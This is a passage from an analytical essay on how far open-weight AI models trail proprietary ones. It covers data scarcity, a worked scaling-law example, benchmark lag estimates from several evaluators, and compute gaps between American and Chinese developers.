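Companies may be able to keep their data from rivals more easily than their methods. In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue (2026) calls the internet a one-time subsidy, decades of writing that nobody produced for AI and that developers could take for free. Depue argues that leading models have resembled one another because developers trained them on largely the same text, and that they should diverge as each company moves on to private collections and specially made tasks. Depue attributes OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's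 in cybersecurity largely to such focused work, and expects data to become "a major moat". Developers already pay outside suppliers roughly $7 billion a year for data, and Depue expects their total data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030.

Depue argues that chips, unlike data, are a commodity because everyone buys the same ones. This is less true in the race between open and proprietary models, because American export controls keep the best chips from many of the leading open developers. If Depue is right about data, those developers would be at a disadvantage in both chips and data.

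Customers are another source of data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports that ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025. If we assume an average of 100 tokens per prompt, that is about 90 trillion tokens a year. Much of this text is repetitive or private, so the useful amount must be far smaller. But an open developer gets no prompts from the copies of its model that other people run.

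None of this helps the leaders much unless they can keep the data. A reader who replied to Depue pointed out that companies with scarce data gain bargaining power as its value rises, and that many will refuse to let an AI laboratory keep any of it. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, data and methods that never spread beyond one company could slow the followers substantially, but wouldn't prevent long-run convergence on loss and test scores as long as some progress is shared.

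### If reinforcement learning makes text less important

Reinforcement learning doesn't need people to write answers for the model to imitate, and developers now put a lot of compute into it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in scale for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5, both released in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning. If most progress now comes from reinforcement learning, a lack of new web text should make little difference to the gap between open and closed models.

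The timing is weak evidence, because around the same time developers also began letting models reason at length before answering and using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work. If so, reinforcement learning mainly improves models at the kinds of work developers build training tasks for.

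Those tasks are data too, and somebody has to make them. To teach a model to use a computer, for example, engineers may have to build working copies of existing websites. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that this can be slow, so the laboratories have outsourced much of it. Depue thinks hard tasks are running out as well. Ho thinks that even if followers copy the leaders' outputs, they will probably still need their own environments and reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of work.

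The rapid gains may not last either. The LessWrong participant thought that if reinforcement learning stopped gaining on pretraining, its growth would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Web text probably matters less than it did, as the third view holds. But developers would then depend on another scarce kind of data that is harder to get for free, so the third view is close to Depue's position.

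### A worked example

DeepMind's scaling law shows how the first two arguments can both be right. Suppose a follower has 10^27 FLOP for pretraining and a leader has 10^28. The example is only illustrative, and uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

In the first case, text is unlimited and both developers use 20 training tokens per parameter. The follower's budget is enough to train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters, as calculated earlier, and the leader's is enough for √10 times as many, or 9.1 trillion.

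In the second case, neither developer can get more than 30 trillion tokens, about what Aschenbrenner says is left of Common Crawl after simple deduplication. Each still uses its whole compute budget, C, so its model has N = C/(6 × 30 trillion) parameters. That is 5.6 trillion for the follower and 56 trillion for the leader.

In the third case, the leader alone finds another 60 trillion tokens, for a total of 90 trillion. With that much data, its budget is enough to train a model with 18.5 trillion parameters.

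| Case | Developer | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited text | Follower | 2.9 | 58 | 0.0236 | 0.0576 | 1.7712 |
| | Leader | 9.1 | 183 | 0.0159 | 0.0417 | 1.7477 |
| Shared shortage | Follower | 5.6 | 30 | 0.0189 | 0.0692 | 1.7780 |
| | Leader | 55.6 | 30 | 0.0086 | 0.0692 | 1.7678 |
| Only the leader escapes | Follower | 5.6 | 30 | 0.0189 | 0.0692 | 1.7780 |
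| | Leader | 18.5 | 90 | 0.0125 | 0.0509 | 1.7534 |

(Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly in the last digit.)

With unlimited text, the leader's loss is 0.024 lower than the follower's. The shared shortage cuts that lead to 0.010. It raises the leader's loss by 0.020 and the follower's by only 0.007, because the leader would have used more of the missing text. The text limit now adds the same amount to both losses, so the leader can only improve by making its model larger. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss just 0.019 lower than the follower's.

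When the leader alone has 90 trillion tokens, its lead is 0.025, slightly more than with unlimited text. If a secret method instead let the leader learn as much from each of its 30 trillion tokens as others learn from three, its lead would be larger, at 0.029, because it wouldn't have to spend compute on reading the extra tokens.

A shortage of text affects the lag differently from the lead. If both developers face the shortage, the follower needs ten times its present compute to match the leader, the same as with unlimited text. If only the follower is short of text, no amount of compute is enough, because even an infinitely large model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.759, compared with the leader's 1.753. The follower would have to find more text or a better method.

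The original constants overstate the importance of text. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the three leads are 0.014, 0.010 and 0.014. The pattern is the same, but the shared shortage removes less than a third of the lead instead of more than half. The follower could also catch up with a leader that had escaped the shortage without finding new text itself, though it would need about a hundred times its current compute, or ten times what the leader had used. If the follower's compute grew tenfold a year, it would be two years behind instead of one.

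So a shortage of text narrows the lead if it limits both sides, but if the leader can get around it and the follower can't, it preserves the lead and makes it much harder to close.

### What the example leaves out

All of this extends the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, which came from training runs on at most 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get less accurate as the predicted run gets larger relative to the runs used for fitting.

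The formula's estimate for the leader's model is especially doubtful in the second case, because the model has only about half a token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for five DeepMind models that had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. The leader's real lead under a shared shortage might therefore be even smaller than 0.010. Its model would also cost ten times as much to run as the follower's.

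In the first case, a company that overtrains its models to cut running costs needs more than 20 tokens per parameter, so it would run short of text sooner than the example suggests.

The example assumes that each developer reads its text only once, and changing this assumption matters more. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and that the benefit fades quickly after about sixteen. In the second case, the follower could reach its ideal 58 trillion tokens by reading the 30 trillion about twice, and the leader could reach 183 trillion by reading them about six times. By the paper's formula, this is equivalent to 57 trillion new tokens for the follower and 159 trillion for the leader, and the lead goes back up to 0.022. Repetition could therefore postpone most of the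 levelling effect, and it helps the leader more because the leader has the compute for more passes. The calculation overstates the leader's advantage, however, because it leaves out the paper's finding that extra parameters lose value when text is scarce.

The example also covers only pretraining, and loss is a poor guide to what a model can do after reinforcement learning. Even for pretraining, a lead of 0.01 is hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues suggest measuring it by how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts the text better. Their formula gives about 113 tokens with unlimited text, 259 under a shared shortage and 107 if only the leader escapes the shortage, all of which would fit on a single page.

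That doesn't settle which model is more useful. Gundlach and colleagues point out that very little text involves elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text. A model that learned them would gain a new ability, but its average loss would barely change.

The same problem affects the value of bought data. At one cent a word, an improbably low price for expert writing, the $7 billion that suppliers receive each year would buy about 0.9 trillion tokens. In the second case, even a trillion extra tokens would widen the leader's lead by only about 0.0005. Nobody could afford to commission the third case's 60 trillion tokens from human writers, so a leader would have to find them in existing archives, collect them from users or generate them by machine. If the smaller amounts that companies buy are worth the money, models must learn things from them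 that they don't learn from the web, and the formula can't measure that.

How close the race is to each of the three cases depends first on whether the public stock is nearly used up. If it holds 300 trillion tokens, neither developer in the example would be short, since even the leader wants only 183 trillion. It also depends on how far developers can stretch the stock, and whether they need a leader's budget to do it. The hardest question is whether bought and synthetic data stay exclusive to the company that paid for them, or whether followers can get similar data from the same suppliers or from the leaders' own models.

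## How far behind open models are, and whether the distance is shrinking

If chips, private data or secret methods give the leading companies a lasting advantage, it should show up when outsiders test open and proprietary models. Many outsiders have done so, and during 2026 their estimates of how far open models lag ranged from about two months to about ten. The estimates differ mostly because the testers measured different things and converted scores into time in different ways.

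### Months and points

The gap between open and proprietary models can be measured as a lag in months or as a difference in score on a given day. How the two relate depends on how fast the best proprietary score rises. If it rises by 2 points a month and open models reach each score four months later, they are 8 points behind. If it starts rising by 4 points a month and the lag stays at four months, the difference grows to 16 points. If the difference stays at 8 points instead, the lag halves to two months.

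When frontier models improve faster, open models can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now".

A single release can also change the gap in points while barely changing the lag in days. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of general ability. The best public proprietary model that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about 6 points more. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to almost 8 points. The lag grew only from 153 days to 156, because it is counted from the previous November, when Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's score.

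Points are also hard to compare over time. Epoch AI reported an average gap of three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. The scale changed between the two reports. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the first set of scores and only 3 points below in the second. On the newer scores, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a strong open model of summer 2025, was 4 points behind GPT-5. The gap in points has therefore probably grown by more than the two published averages suggest.

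### Looking back from a release date

Raschka measures an open model's lag at release by counting the days from when a public proprietary model first matched or beat its score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes to compare models across time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

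On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the same calculation gave a lag of 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open model overtook it on this index, the lag had reached 194 days by 3 November, and K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 the next day. A list of release-day lags includes only the low points, which makes open models look closer than they are on an average day.

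The top proprietary score rises in steps, so a small difference in an open model's score can make a large difference in its measured lag. GLM-5.1, an open model from Z.ai, scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, just below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was then exactly eight months old. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and scored 151.6, just above GPT-5, so its lag was only five months. Both lags are longer than Epoch AI's average of four months for the period, evidently because Epoch AI matches models more loosely.

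The steps can also understate how far behind a model is when it falls between two of them. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, because the first proprietary model to reach its score was the recently released GPT-4o. But GPT-4o may have scored well above Llama, as it did on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for that era. No open model matched GPT-4o on those tests until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

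Past results also can't show how long the current leader will stay ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison on 3 December with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. The wait for an open model to match that score could be longer or shorter than 93 days.

### The main measurements

Two government bodies run their own tests of the strongest open models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026) and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers hacking skills, the same month. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the same skills for Epoch AI in October. Another comparison, made before Kimi K3 appeared, pooled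 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, on the day the weights came out | Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days; DeepSeek-R1: 130; Kimi K3: 95; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64; Amazon Ergo: 175 |
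| 17-benchmark comparison | First half of 2026 | Time between a proprietary and an open model passing the same score | Public tests: 4–6 months; private tests: 8–10 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Questions about 60 photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
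| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |

The lags for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's row run from the release dates of the American models CAISI judged most similar, GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. Mozilla estimates that Chinese open-weight models lag by about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

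p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each subject area. It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

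### Public and private tests

A developer may build training tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or may fail to remove the benchmark's questions from the training text. Training on a rival's outputs may also raise scores more than ability. Private tests are harder to prepare for, and open models usually lag further behind on them.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best-documented case. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI judged it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

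| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

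Preparation may explain part of this pattern, but a test's difficulty seems to matter as well as its secrecy. V4 Pro looks close to the frontier on tests where all the models score above 90%, so none can be far ahead. It did badly on the hacking challenges, even though those are public.

GLM-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison because two of the tests cover the same subject. Z.ai rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI found it only about 4 percentage points behind the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs (75% to 79%), but 18 points behind on the private PortBench (42% to 60%).

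The comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same thing on a larger scale. It set a series of scores for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first proprietary model passed each score the first open model did. Of the roughly 110 lags measured, the recent ones averaged four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The researchers suspected that the lag on real work was longer still, since even private benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and developers train on many tasks of that kind.

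Private tests can exaggerate the lag too. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another hosting company, which may run the model less well. CAISI avoids this problem by running the weights on its own rented chips. Exposure to test questions could also raise proprietary models' scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the semi-private ARC-AGI questions pass through the proprietary companies' servers whenever someone tests their models. Small details of a test also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a special prompt that Z.ai recommends.

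Open and proprietary developers can both tune their models to public tests, so tuning makes the lag look shorter only if open developers do more of it or gain more from it. The two-to-one difference between private and public tests suggests that they do, though some of the difference may come from the problems with private testing.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models when it launched in July range from almost nothing to about six months. Before the launch, American officials and AI companies had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Those results suggest that K3 was almost level with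 the best American models. Raschka's index puts it level with GPT-5.5, which was released three months before K3's weights. thezvi put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six, noting that Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, with far more tokens than Fable or Sol typically use.

### The choice of tasks

AISI's results differ by task as well as by model. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyber tasks even when it was new.

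Longer tasks may expose weaknesses that short ones don't, since one failure can stop the whole attack. But AISI treats results from the longer tasks as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

An index that averages several tests can hide differences like these. Suppose an index gives equal weight to coding and reasoning. The best proprietary score rises by 10 points a month in coding and 2 in reasoning, and an open model is one month behind in coding and nine in reasoning, an average of five months. That puts the open model 10 points behind in coding and 18 in reasoning, or 14 on the index. The best index score rises by 6 points a month, so the lag on the index is only 2.3 months. The index gives more weight to the lag in whichever subject is improving fastest. If open developers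 are closest to the frontier in that subject, as they seem to be in coding, the index understates their average lag.

### The trend line that reached zero

Something like this probably explains the June forecast that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Dborin, the founder of the AI hosting company Doubleword, based the forecast on a chart shared on Twitter. It showed the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of model ability, shrinking steadily since the summer of 2024. The line of best fit reached zero about six months after the forecast.

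Dborin found that the average lag across 18 Artificial Analysis measures had stayed flat at just under five months, even though the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

By Raschka's calculation, K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind on 3 December. The newest major open release, Amazon Ergo, had come out two days earlier and was about six months behind. Raschka used the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, so this is not an exact check of Dborin's line. But a 31-point difference at the top is too large to call a tie.

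The release-day lag shrank for a while, as the line projected, from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But a lag is harder to cut as it nears zero. An open developer can cut it from ten months to five by matching an older model, but to eliminate it, the developer has to beat every public proprietary model on the day the weights come out.

### Models that the public cannot use

Most of these lags are measured from the day a proprietary model became public. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their true lead may be longer.

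Open models can be further behind when the comparison includes proprietary models that aren't publicly available, such as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. On an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. CAISI later tested models on ExploitBench, which measures whether they can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, which was 20 points behind GPT-5.5, the best public model, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were fairly close on CAISI's other cyber test and on PortBench, so Mythos Preview's lead over public models was mainly in building exploits.

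In September, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported on Anthropic's behalf that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Barry's measurement for Epoch AI found a similar gap, with GLM-5.3 scoring where the proprietary frontier had been six or seven months earlier.

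Even a model meant for the public exists for some time before its release. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. Amazon Ergo reached Fable 5's level about nine and a half months after that mid-February date, compared with six months after Fable 5's release. The longer figure exaggerates the gap, because Amazon must also have finished training Ergo some time before it published the weights.

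These delays can also distort the trend. The public lag shrinks if the leading companies start holding their models back for longer and grows if they release them sooner, even when the real gap in capability hasn't changed.

### Whether the lag has been shrinking

The best evidence about the trend comes from groups that have repeated their own measurements, but their results disagree. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June.

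A two-month change is weak evidence of a trend. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average during the agentic era. An open model that scores slightly higher can match one later release, which could by itself shorten its lag by nearly two months. But Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's long-run chart in May showed the gap widening. The comparison of 17 benchmarks also found that the gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests.

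All of those measurements predate Kimi K3. The two government institutes tested it together in July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker in cyber than the newest frontier models, but clearly ahead of earlier open models. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The steps are not equally hard, so these averages don't convert neatly into a lag in months.

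The lag probably grew between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, then shrank as GLM-5.2, K3 and K3.1 Pro came out. The recent narrowing is some evidence that open models will catch up, but it could also be part of a cycle in which the lag grows and shrinks. A few good releases in six months aren't enough to tell which is happening.

The present lag is also probably longer than 93 days on tests that developers could not prepare for. In the 17-benchmark comparison, lags were about 1.8 times as long on private tests as on public ones. If that ratio still holds and the Progress Index is comparable to a public test, a 93-day lag on the index would mean a lag of about five and a half months on private tests. That is within the four to six months that Lambert and Brand gave for the best Chinese models on 2 December.

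## Whether a tenfold disadvantage in compute can be overcome

A lag of four to six months is short for developers with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute. Either compute matters less than Ho thinks, or these developers get much more out of each chip than their rivals do.

### How large the disadvantage is

Ho's tenfold figure compares Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 with that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI found an even wider gap for OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Alibaba, which has a large cloud business. The ratio is similar for training compute, at least for early reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25, though the o1 figure is little more than a guess.

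In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on each roof, worked out how much power the building could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. The site's roughly 113,000 working chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about a year at Horinger and less than four weeks at Colossus 2. Horinger probably serves many customers, so no single developer could use all of it for a year.

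Comparisons between the two countries give very different ratios. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares chip production, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* compares investment, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares data centre capacity.

| What is compared | Larger side | Smaller side | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
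| Compute spending, 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax and Z.ai combined | Over 10 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 10 | Epoch AI |
| Compute at one site | Colossus 2 | Horinger | About 14 | Cottier and Bye |
| Total compute of chips produced | Nvidia | Huawei | About 25 | Somala and Bye |
| AI investment | United States | China | 5 to 7 | Rhodium Group |
| Data centre capacity | United States (56 GW) | China (over 24 GW) | About 2.3 | Everlyn and colleagues |

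China has plenty of buildings and a fair amount of money, but it lacks chips. The ratio of 25 overstates the problem for Chinese developers, because they also use Nvidia chips that they rent abroad or obtain by evading export controls. But the shortage won't end soon. Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip, and export controls restrict the supply. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The American government is also still tightening the controls, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, which reported a new Commerce Department rule in November 2026.

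The effective disadvantage implied by a given lag depends on how fast the frontier moves. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a lag of four to six months corresponds to an effective disadvantage of 2.2 to 3.2 times. The real growth may be faster. One guess, in another Epoch AI essay, is that better methods and data alone cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows fortyfold, and the same lag corresponds to a disadvantage of 3.4 to 6.3 times. So a follower with a tenth of the compute seems to have made up a factor of between 1.6 and 4.6, which is a real achievement but well short of the factor of ten needed to catch up.

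### Experiments and customers

The final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends on compute. Most of the money goes to experiments, because a change that helps a small model often doesn't help a large one, and the only way to find out whether it will is to train models of several sizes.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, an American start-up building coding models, tests changes to its training recipe. For each proposed change, the company trains three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will help at full size. Every few weeks it also tests the whole recipe at a tenth of full size.

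Suppose the largest of the three test models takes 1% as much compute as the final run, and all three together take 1.11%. If one idea in ten works and the finished recipe needs 30 that work, the developer has to test 300 ideas, which takes 3.3 times as much compute as the final run. Including the final run, the total is 4.3 times. A follower who already knew which 30 ideas worked, and tested only those, would need 1.3 times. In this example, the follower needs about a third as much compute as the developer, which would account for most of the disadvantage that followers seem to have overcome.

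Real followers probably save less. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn the answers from the leaders. A laboratory that hears a method works still has to find the settings that make it work in its own model.

Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. Producing or reading a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so serving 99 trillion tokens would use about as much compute as pretraining did. A service that handled ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion prompts a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would process that many in about 40 days.

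Companies with few customers can put a larger share of their compute into research and training. If a leader has ten units of compute and uses half to serve customers, while a follower has one unit and uses a fifth, the leader's advantage in research and training compute is 6.25 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Chinese researchers still feel the shortage. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Moonshot's staff were shocked by a joking suggestion that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to work with. The benefit also shrinks when a model becomes popular, as Moonshot found when demand for K3 exceeded its capacity. Leaders also have far more customers, who pay for the chips used to serve them.

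### What Kimi K3's new design saved

Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from each unit of compute as K2, which is the best-known example of an open developer getting more out of limited chips. Magic puts K2's pretraining compute at 2.95 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot is right, the K3 recipe could produce a model as good as K2 with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Part of the gain comes from Kimi Delta Attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. For each new token, the model checks what the summary already holds on the subject and adds only the difference, while older material gradually fades.

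K3 also changes how information passes up through the model. Each layer of a language model normally receives the plain sum of the outputs of all the layers below it. With what Moonshot calls Attention Residuals, a layer can draw more heavily on the earlier layers that are useful for the current token. K3's mixture of experts is also sparser, with each token passing through a smaller share of the blocks, so the model can store a great deal without doing much more arithmetic. Moonshot credits the rest of the gain to better training and data.

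But Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, a year before K3, and everyone else improved in that year too. Most of the estimates Epoch AI collected put progress in pretraining methods at several times a year, although the error bars are very wide. Magic quotes a gain of 3.3 times over K2 for Meta's Muse Spark, against 2.5 for K3. These are companies' own figures and may not be strictly comparable. Still, they give no reason to think that Moonshot's methods improved faster than those of richer companies, and a gain of 2.5 times in a year looks like what a company needs just to keep up.

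A shortage of compute seems to encourage good ideas. A failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are small, so a poorer laboratory can try stranger designs. DeepSeek invented a way to compress what a model stores about earlier tokens. It also invented a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same task, which removes the need for a second model to predict the score. But DeepSeek published both methods, so the leading laboratories could use them too.

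### Methods that pay off more at larger scale

Some methods may give a larger benefit to developers with more compute, even when everyone can use them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of a decade of efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because their effects overlapped, the improvements together saved a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

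Earlier research had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues could account for much of it only by looking at how the gains change with scale. The main gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew.

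If the remaining loss falls as C^−p with the old method and as C^−q with the new one, the old method needs f times as much compute to match the new one, where

f ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

and C is the compute used with the new method. When q is larger than p, the saving grows with every increase in compute. On the study's figures, the saving relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year while the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold, with no new inventions at all. A tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the saving. Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, the move to Transformers and the later correction in how developers balance model size against text account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

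The evidence for the percentage is limited. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusion depends on extrapolating the trend lines by about five orders of magnitude. The same essay argues that better data explains much of the progress, a factor these experiments didn't test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study may understate its case, because later work found that the benefit of a mixture of experts also grows with scale, whereas the study treated it as a constant factor of two.

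Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from new methods. That is true relative to old methods, but it doesn't widen a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Once both sides use Transformers, the follower still needs ten times its present compute to match the leader. The leading Chinese laboratories are also large developers by the study's standards. Pretraining DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 740 times as much compute as the 2023 run to which the study extrapolates. Those who gain less are mostly university researchers and people working on laptops at home.

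Scale matters more for inventing the next method. A laboratory that can run only small tests may discard changes that help only in large models, because they can look worthless at small scale. It may also adopt changes that help small models but harm large ones. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but eventually does harm when compute is plentiful. A follower can avoid these mistakes by waiting for a laboratory with more compute to find the answer, which keeps it close to the leader but still behind.

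### Magic's fiftyfold claim

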